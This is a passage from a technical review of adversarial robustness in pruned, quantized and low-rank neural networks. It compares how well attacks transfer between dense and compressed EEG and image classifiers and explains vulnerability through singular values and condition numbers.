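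| EEGNet, 30% pruned | 57.47% | 23.06% | 34.41 points |
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 34.78 points |
| EEGNet, 70% pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% | 1.95 points |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 34.85 points |
| EEGNet, 8-bit during training | 57.45% | 22.52% | 34.93 points |
| ShallowConvNet, dense | 57.73% | 42.39% | 15.34 points |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% | 15.35 points |
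| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 57.60% | 42.08% | 15.52 points |

Every compressed network except the 70%-pruned one is within one point of its dense version on both kinds of accuracy. Accuracy under attack differs far more between architectures, by almost 20 points.

To measure transfer, the researchers define transfer efficiency as the accuracy lost to transferred examples divided by the accuracy lost to direct ones:

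$$\text{TE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

All three accuracies are measured on the target network. A value of 1 means that the transferred examples lower accuracy as much as a direct attack does. For instance, examples made on the dense EEGNet lowered the accuracy of the version quantized after training to 22.78%, so the transfer efficiency is (57.42 − 22.78)/(57.42 − 22.57), or 0.994.

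| Compressed network | Dense to compressed | Compressed to dense | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit during training | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Pruning half the weights weakened transfer in both directions, while 8-bit quantization hardly affected it. The pruning effect appeared in all nine people, in both directions and on both architectures, but it was small. For EEGNet, transferred examples left accuracy about 1.3 points higher than direct ones at an efficiency of 0.963, and about 2.5 points higher at 0.928. An attacker who has only the public dense network is therefore almost as effective as one who has the compressed network.

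### What the gradients explain

The gradient cosines follow the same pattern as transfer efficiency, as expected from the 2018 derivation. At 30% sparsity, where transfer changed little, the cosine for EEGNet was still 0.990. However, the cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why examples from the pruned EEGNet transfer less well than examples from the dense one. That difference must come from something the approximation leaves out, such as how the gradients change over the 20 steps.

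An l-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the researchers also counted how often the two networks' signs agreed. For EEGNet, they agreed on 86.1% of entries after 50% pruning and on 98.6% after 8-bit quantization. If all entries were the same size, disagreement on 13.9% of them would reduce the first step's effect on the loss by about 28%. The measured efficiency fell by only 4% to 7%, perhaps because the signs mostly disagree where the gradient is close to zero and has little effect on the loss.

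Across types of compression, gradient similarity is clearly linked to better transfer. Within a single type, however, attacks did not consistently transfer better for people whose networks had more similar gradients. The researchers therefore don't treat gradient similarity as a proven cause of transfer.

### Checks and limits

The transfer results show no sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples built on the dense EEGNet left the accuracy of both 8-bit versions about 0.2 points higher than direct attacks did. In a pilot test, average accuracy was the same after 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, so a longer attack probably wouldn't have changed the results.

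These experiments simulated 8-bit arithmetic in software. To check the simulation, the researchers used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running neural networks on devices, to run one seed of the networks quantized after training. For EEGNet, the device's predictions matched the simulation's on 97.4% of clean inputs and 97.8% of adversarial ones. For ShallowConvNet, they matched on about 95% of both. The device could fall back to 32-bit arithmetic where necessary, so this did not test a fully 8-bit network.

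The researchers limit their conclusions to one dataset, two convolutional networks, unstructured magnitude pruning and one 8-bit scheme. They tested only gradient-based attacks on the digital signal. An attacker who had to interfere with the electrodes would face constraints that this experiment doesn't include.

### The over-pruned network

The 70%-pruned EEGNet has the highest accuracy under PGD (24.01%) of the six EEGNet versions and by far the smallest drop in accuracy. The attack turns only 7.5% of its correct predictions into errors, compared with 60% for the dense network. These results alone would make it look like the most robust of the six.

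But its clean accuracy is 25.96%, and guessing among four classes gives about 25%. The attack lowers accuracy only slightly because the network is already close to chance, which is why *AERIAL* labels it a case of over-compression. Clean accuracy at 50% sparsity gave no sign of this failure, since it was slightly higher than in the dense network.

Transfer efficiency doesn't make the comparison reliable, because its denominator for this network is only 1.95 points. A one-point difference in accuracy, which could easily be noise, would change whether transfer looked perfect or poor. The efficiency would be about 1 if transferred examples left the network's accuracy at 24%, but about 0.5 if they left it at 25%.

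### Why earlier studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different bit widths. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues quantized the weights and activations of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Attack results hardly changed above 8 bits, but at 4 bits most attacks transferred less well in both directions. They attribute this mainly to clipping. If a dense network's activation rises from 1.5 to 3 under attack, but the compressed network can't store anything above 1, both values become 1 and the change disappears.

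Also in 2019, Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between full-precision networks and networks with 1 to 4 bits. They attribute this to differences in the gradients and to rounding that erases small changes. These findings are compatible with the near-perfect transfer at 8 bits in *AERIAL*, because 8 bits provide 256 levels and 2 bits provide only four. *TREND* (2020) reports a similar effect when the input image itself has very few bits, and transfer is much stronger in one direction than the other.

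Attackers may be able to improve poor transfer at low bit widths by building the attack on a better substitute network. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that a substitute with an extremely low bit width greatly improved transfer to networks with other architectures. Fine-tuning the substitute at several bit widths at once improved transfer further.

How well attacks transfer to a pruned network depends on whether it started as the dense network they were built on. Zhao and colleagues pruned finished networks and found that adversarial examples still transferred well when the pruning was light. For comparison, they trained two copies of each dense network from different random initial weights. Only 60% of DeepFool examples transferred between the CIFAR-10 copies, and 7% between the MNIST copies. A lightly pruned network shares most of its weights with its source, so one would expect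 strong transfer.

In the results section of the same paper, Zhao and colleagues report that adversarial examples from very sparse networks no longer worked on the dense one, but in their conclusion they write that such attacks work effectively. The results section is probably more reliable because it describes the plotted accuracies directly. Either way, these very sparse networks had lost much of their clean accuracy, so people would be unlikely to deploy them.

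*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co and colleagues, 2020) compares pruning during training with pruning after it. The attacks were universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image, and were tested on ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a budget of 10 levels out of 255. Patterns made on networks pruned after training harmed the dense network as much as patterns made on the dense network itself. Patterns made on a network pruned during training harmed it only about half as much.

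They conclude that pruning during training changes which features a network learns. That may be true, but the pruned network was apparently also trained separately from the dense one, which weakens transfer even without pruning. It was also much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 79.5% against 94.0%. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on SVHN the two networks' accuracies were within half a point of each other and the pruned one still resisted transferred patterns better. Testing the patterns on a second dense network, trained from a different random start, would have shown how much of the effect came from pruning.

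The same study found that transferred attacks were more effective than direct attacks on quantized CIFAR-10 networks. Patterns made on the quantized networks themselves caused errors on 54% to 63% of images, while patterns from the dense network and from networks pruned after training caused errors on at least 67%. These results would put transfer efficiency above 1, which is a sign of gradient masking.

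### When every network is already at the floor

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, reached the most reassuring conclusion, that pruning does not undermine robustness. They made adversarial examples on four dense convolutional networks and tested them on versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. Most accuracies changed by about a percentage point or less. For instance, a dense ResNet50 classified 7.8% of the CIFAR-10 PGD examples correctly, and versions without the filters with the smallest l2 norms classified between 7.1% and 8.3% correctly.

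Guessing would score 10%, and none of these networks had accuracy far above that. The PGD budget was 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Another iterative attack had a budget of 1, which would let the attacker replace the image entirely if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With budgets this large, even examples built on a network that poorly matches the target can reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing. *AERIAL* shows the same tendency on a smaller scale, as transfer efficiency moved towards 1 when the attacks approached saturation.

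The weaker Carlini-Wagner attack is more informative because it left accuracy well above the floor. Its examples lowered the dense ResNet50's accuracy from 78.1% to 68.3%, and lowered the accuracy of a version with half its filters removed from 70.4% to 60.4%. These drops are almost equal, at 9.8 and 10.0 points, so the pruned network's lower accuracy under attack mostly reflects its lower clean accuracy, not a loss of robustness.

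Vora and colleagues never attacked the pruned networks directly, so their results only measure transfer. An attacker with access to the pruned weights might find adversarial examples that work better.

### Inputs that fool only the compressed network

Many evaluators make adversarial examples on the dense network, run them through the compressed one, and call the two networks equally robust if they behave alike. *Spear* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test can miss inputs that change the compressed network's answer but not the dense network's. Its evaluation searches for such inputs by rewarding disagreement between the two networks while keeping the change to the image small.

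Yu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet classifiers and object detectors. It lowered the compressed classifiers' accuracy about as much as standard attacks did, or more, but had little effect on the dense classifiers. It also damaged the compressed detectors more than PGD did. At the smaller of two budgets, it reduced one 8-bit detector's average precision to 36.2, compared with 38.3 under PGD. They don't report the dense detectors' results on these inputs, so the evidence that the method has little effect on dense networks comes only from the classifiers.

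An earlier study, *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022), suggests how common such inputs are. It compared three ImageNet networks with their 8-bit versions. The 8-bit versions were only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images, one version was right and the other wrong. An attack with access to both versions and a perturbation limit of 8/255 fooled the 8-bit version but not the original on 92% to 97% of the test images. For pruned networks, it fooled only the pruned version on 98% to 100%. Ordinary PGD on the 8-bit networks fooled only the 8-bit version on 30% to 51% of images, though it isn't designed to do that.

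These results are consistent with the near-perfect transfer to 8-bit networks in *AERIAL*. High transfer efficiency means that examples made for the dense network also work on the compressed one. Many other examples can still work only on the compressed network, and a search that uses only the dense network cannot target them. A company that checks a suspicious image by running it through the dense network on its servers could therefore see a correct answer and conclude that nothing is wrong.

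Hao and colleagues found the gap much harder to exploit in an adversarially trained ResNet50. PGD fooled the 8-bit version but not the original on 10.5% of images, and their own attack reached 12.8% with one setting.

Adversarial examples made on the dense network can miss inputs of this kind, so an evaluator should also attack the compressed network directly and count an image as vulnerable if either attack fools it.

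## Does compression itself make a network more or less vulnerable?

Pruning a moderate share of a network's weights usually changes its robustness little and sometimes improves it. Pruning nearly all of them can make the network easier to attack even before its accuracy on clean inputs drops. Networks that depend on a few strong units or directions compress well but tend to be more vulnerable. Published conclusions seem more contradictory than this, largely because researchers tested different sparsities and measured robustness differently.

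### Two opposite conclusions from 2018

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that sparser networks are more robust, up to a point. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, concluded that pruned networks are more vulnerable. NeurIPS published the first paper, and one of the conference's reviewers complained that the paper didn't address this difference.

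Guo and colleagues gradually pruned MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by repeatedly removing the smallest remaining weights and retraining. They measured accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. They also measured the average l2 perturbation that DeepFool needed, counting images the network already misclassified as zero. Both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold that varied between networks, then fell. Two other attacks, a randomized single-step attack and Carlini-Wagner, gave similar results.

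Wang and colleagues instead pruned in a single step and retrained for ten epochs. For each type of pruning, they chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy. The table shows their MNIST results for ordinary training.

| Network | Clean | Single step, 0.1 | Single step, 0.3 | PGD, 0.3 | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.0% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| 98% of weights removed | 99.0% | 47.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
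| 75% of filters removed | 98.8% | 52.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 52.6% |

PGD fools all three networks on almost every image, so it can't show which is more vulnerable. The evidence that weight pruning made the network more vulnerable comes from the white-box single-step attack, since pruning lowered accuracy under the black-box attack by only 0.4 points.

The two studies overlap at very high sparsity because Guo and colleagues also tested two networks that earlier work had pruned to 98% and 99%, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5.

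| Network | Accuracy, single step at 0.1 | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, 98.21% sparse | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, 99.07% sparse | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The two groups agree that pruning convolutional MNIST networks to 98% to 99% sparsity lowers their accuracy under attack. With the same attack and budget, accuracy fell by 11 points for LeNet-5 and by 23 points for Wang and colleagues' convolutional network. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary networks at only one sparsity for each type of pruning, so their results can't rule out that milder pruning improves robustness.

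Whether pruning appears to make a network more or less vulnerable can depend on the measure. Pruning LeNet-300-100 raised its accuracy under attack by 12 points, which suggests it became less vulnerable, but lowered its average DeepFool distance by a fifth, which suggests the opposite.

Clean accuracy was a poor guide to the sparsity threshold beyond which robustness fell. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues added a training penalty that made more of LeNet-5's units output zero. As the share of inactive units feeding the last fully connected layer rose from 51% to 97.5%, accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 73.9% to 77.3%, but it fell to 67.4% when 99.6% were inactive. Clean accuracy stayed between 99.1% and 99.2% throughout.

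They also proved that, if pruning removes weights at random, an upper bound on the network's expected Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity rises. The proof assumes that the surviving weights keep their values, but retraining changes them.

### Pruning tested with PGD

Pavlitska and colleagues judged in their 2023 review that the studies with positive results for pruning included considerably more experiments than the negative ones. However, neither of the two positive studies of pruning without adversarial training reported results for PGD. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that retraining after pruning is crucial, but Wang and colleagues also retrained their networks, so retraining alone can't explain the disagreement.

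Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) provide some of the missing evidence in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, which introduced ANP-VS. They ran PGD at several budgets on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and on a version that had lost 76% of its units to Bayesian pruning. At a budget of 0.01, which leaves many images correctly classified, the dense network had 40.5% accuracy and the pruned one 41.7%. At 0.05, they had 4.16% and 4.21%. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so pruning seems to have had almost no effect on vulnerability.

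With adversarial training, the type of pruning matters a lot. Wang and colleagues combined PGD training with pruning on MNIST:

| Pruning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% of weights | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| 94% of weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| 40% of filters | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| 65% of filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |

Removing 65% of the filters lowered adversarial accuracy by 17 points and clean accuracy by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the same researchers found a tiny benefit from milder pruning. Accuracy under PGD was 47.1% for the dense network, 47.3% with 70% of the weights removed and 47.8% with half the filters removed, and clean accuracy didn't fall. They suspect that a network needs extra capacity to classify the whole neighbourhood of each image correctly, so heavy pruning harms robustness before it harms clean accuracy.

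Madaan and colleagues found a larger benefit with ANP-VS, which outperformed plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 up to about 80% sparsity. Beyond that, both clean and adversarial accuracy declined, which they attribute to lost capacity and the removal of robust features.

But the comparison is with a dense network trained by a different method, so the gain doesn't come from sparsity alone. As a control, they pruned a network using clean images, fixed the pruning mask, and then began adversarial training. This network was only marginally more robust than the dense one and had lower clean accuracy. Learning the mask on adversarial images raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.85% to 55.63%, even without the vulnerability suppression loss. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the method chooses and trains the units.

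*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 80%-sparse networks beat dense ones under single-step attacks and PGD at nearly every strength tested, on two image datasets showing the same kinds of objects in different visual styles. The method removes weights that respond strongly to a change of style. The paper suggests that attacks exploit the same weights, but acknowledges that sensitivity to style differs from sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

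Pavlitska and colleagues also report that pruned networks can be much more robust than networks of the same small size trained from scratch. That is a good reason to prune a large network rather than train a small one, but it doesn't mean the pruned network is more robust than the original.

### Why a few strong directions matter

Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation that applies regardless of how a network became compressible. When a few of a weight matrix's rows or singular values are much larger than the rest, an engineer can compress the matrix by discarding the smaller ones with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker can also exploit the imbalance.

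The explanation relies on two ways of measuring a matrix. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures its overall size. The operator norm is the most that the matrix can enlarge any change in its input. For changes measured in the l2 norm, it equals the largest singular value, since each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches changes in one direction. Consider

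$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have a Frobenius norm of √50, or about 7.07. The singular values are 5 and 5 for *A*, and 7 and 1 for *B*. A perturbation of length 0.2 grows to 1.0 under *A*, whatever its direction. Under *B*, it grows to 1.4 along the first singular direction and stays at 0.2 along the second. An attacker who can choose the direction therefore does more damage to *B*.

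*B* is also easier to compress. Discarding its smaller singular value loses 1 out of a total of 8, while discarding one from *A* loses 5 out of 10. Barsbey and colleagues turn this relation into a bound. Suppose an *h*-by-*h* matrix *W* keeps its *k* largest singular values. Let *t* be the share of the total that it loses, and let *d* be the relative drop from the largest value to the *k*-th largest. Then

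$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-t}{1-d}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. In words, the largest possible stretch is at most the overall size of the matrix times a factor that grows as fewer singular values dominate and as those few become more unequal.

With *k* = 1, the drop *d* is zero. The bound is 0.5 × √2 × √50 = 5 for *A*, which is exact, and 0.875 × √2 × √50 = 8.75 for *B*, whose true value is 7. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the operator norm itself is higher, so the paper also gives a lower one:

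$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-h\,t^2}{k}}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

This gives 5 for *A* and 6.96 for *B*. The largest singular value of *B* therefore lies between 6.96 and 8.75, so it is larger than that of *A*.

For l-infinity attacks, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. It grows when a few rows, and hence a few units, hold most of the weight, but shrinks when the weight within a row is concentrated on a few entries. The rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) both have Euclidean length 5, but their absolute sums are 7 and 5. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can therefore move the first unit's weighted sum by 0.7 and the second's by only 0.5.

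This helps explain why removing individual weights and removing whole units can have different effects. For linear classifiers, Guo and colleagues found that weight pruning improved accuracy under l-infinity attacks but didn't increase the average l2 distance. Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from dominant rows under l-infinity attacks, but not the harm from a few dominant singular values under l2 attacks.

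In a deep network, the stretching can multiply from layer to layer. Three layers like *B* could enlarge a perturbation 343 times, compared with 125 times for three layers like *A*, but only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. These directions rarely line up perfectly, so the bound for the whole network includes a correction for their alignment. In the small networks where that bound tracked the loss gap closely, it was still about ten times too high.

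### Experiments on compressible networks

To isolate the effect of concentration, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the hidden layer's singular values and reset the layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every training step. A stronger penalty left fewer dominant singular values, so the researchers could discard more of the small ones without reducing the networks' accuracy. However, adversarial accuracy fell sharply as the penalty increased.

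They also measured how far attacks moved the hidden features relative to the features' size on the clean image:

$$\frac{\|z_{\text{adv}} - z\|_2}{\|z\|_2}$$

This relative movement rose as the networks became more compressible, and the perturbations pointed more towards the dominant directions. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, perturbations against an ordinary network used all 20 of the strongest directions, while those against a compressible network concentrated on a few. In one example, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. A query attack without access to the weights also did so, after about 200 steps.

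The pattern held when the researchers made either a few rows or a few singular values dominate in larger CIFAR-10 networks, including ResNet18. They attacked these networks with AutoPGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, at a quarter of the usual budgets because the full budgets leave ordinary networks with almost no accuracy. Adversarial accuracy generally fell as compressibility rose, although in ResNet18 it first rose slightly as rows became more unequal. The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy also fell, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the result. The full AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack produced the same pattern, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

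They then fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The table shows the results for a standard vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a variant called Swin on SVHN. A stronger penalty makes fewer rows dominate.

| Penalty | ViT clean | ViT adversarial | ViT ratio | Swin clean | Swin adversarial | Swin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
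| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 0.42 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 0.25 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 0.14 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 0.13 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.10 |

The Swin network lost 30 points of adversarial accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. The researchers found the same trend in CLIP, a network that matches images to text. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with the penalty, then tested it on classifying ImageNet images without training it for that task.

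Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy overall, at the usual budget of 8/255, but the more compressible networks were still less robust. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations. By contrast, enlarging all the weights made networks easier to attack with perturbations made for each image, but not with universal ones. This fits the theory, because a dominant direction is the same for every image.

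### Compressible is not the same as compressed

Most of these comparisons are between unpruned networks. They show that training a network to be compressible can make it vulnerable, but not that pruning does. Removing whole rows, or the smallest singular values, from a trained matrix can't raise its largest singular value. For example, if *B* loses its second row, its largest singular value stays at 7. Pruning can still shrink the gap between class scores, and retraining can make the remaining weights larger.

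Barsbey and colleagues also tested actual pruning by adversarially training one ResNet18 with the row penalty and one without it, then removing filters from both. The compressible network never exceeded the clean or adversarial accuracy that the other network had before pruning, but at high pruning ratios it kept considerably more of both. It may therefore still be the better choice when most of the filters have to be removed.

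Retraining after pruning caused further damage in their experiments. Adversarial accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased, even when they retrained on adversarial examples.

Some pruning methods seem to avoid the problem indirectly. HARP, from the adversarial pruning benchmark, produced smaller operator norms than ordinary pruning without explicitly controlling them. HARP's adversarial training might explain the difference, but a second method, which rearranges filters and doesn't use adversarial training, also reduced the norms.

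### Condition numbers

The largest singular value measures how much a layer can amplify a perturbation, but not how the layer changes the image itself. The condition number compares the most and the least that a matrix can stretch an input. It is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 1 for *A* and 7 for *B*. If the information that identifies an image lies in *B*'s second direction and the perturbation lies in the first, the perturbation becomes seven times larger relative to that information.

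In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) tracked condition numbers in networks trained with low-rank weight matrices. In a LeNet-5 with 80% fewer parameters, the condition numbers of the layers rose sharply during training, while those of the full network grew only moderately. The researchers argue that some singular values become very large to compensate for the missing parameters. Their remedy, CondLR, keeps the singular values in each layer within a narrow band, so the condition number stays below 1 plus a chosen tolerance.

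The table gives their results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
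| CondLR, tolerance 0.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| CondLR, tolerance 0 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Limiting the condition number recovered much of the robustness that plain low-rank training lost, and at 50% compression one version was more robust than the full network. But at the same compression, the network with a condition number of exactly 1 was 10.5 points less robust than the one whose condition number could be slightly higher. Two uncompressed networks with condition numbers of 1 were also slightly less robust than the ordinary network, so conditioning is evidently only part of the explanation. The attack took a single small step, and a stronger one could change these differences.

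*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) explains why moderate sparsity might help while extreme sparsity hurts. Removing weights lowers an upper limit on the network's local Lipschitz constant, which should improve robustness. At high sparsity, however, the condition number rises sharply and can cancel the benefit. The paper therefore recommends limiting the condition number during training. This explanation would fit the rise and fall in robustness that Guo and colleagues observed, although they didn't measure condition numbers.

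### When the average falls and the worst case rises

The vulnerability score averages distortion over features, so it can improve while the most sensitive direction gets worse. Suppose *A* and *B* are two versions of the same hidden layer, without an activation function. The image has two input values, both 0, and the correct class leads the wrong one by

$$g = z_1 + 0.1\,z_2 + 0.6$$

so both versions classify the image correctly with a lead of 0.6. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the best attack lowers both inputs by 0.1.

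| | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the two features | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.1 |
| Average distortion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Largest movement | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lead after the attack | 0.05 | −0.11 |

*B* has the lower vulnerability score, but the attack succeeds only against *B*. The score is an average, and it fell because the movement of the second feature fell by 0.4 while that of the first rose by only 0.2. The prediction depends mostly on the first feature, so the average doesn't reflect the effect on the prediction. The l2 length of the movement doesn't reflect it either, because it is about 0.71 for both matrices.

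Removing *B*'s second feature would lower the average to 0.35 if the evaluator counts the removed feature as zero, but the first feature would still move by 0.7 and the attack would still succeed.

The average can also move in the right direction. An l2 attack with a budget of 0.1 would put almost all of its perturbation into the first input. The average distortion would then be just over 0.25 for *A*, because the second feature also moves a little, and about 0.35 for *B*, which ranks them correctly. This is closer to what Barsbey and colleagues saw on MNIST, where relative movement rose as adversarial accuracy fell.

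For each of 1,000 test images, Barsbey and colleagues divided how far the features moved by the length of the perturbation. The mean and maximum of this ratio rose together across networks of different compressibility. The average over images was therefore a reasonable guide to the most sensitive image in those networks, but this result doesn't show whether an average over features would have revealed the most sensitive direction.
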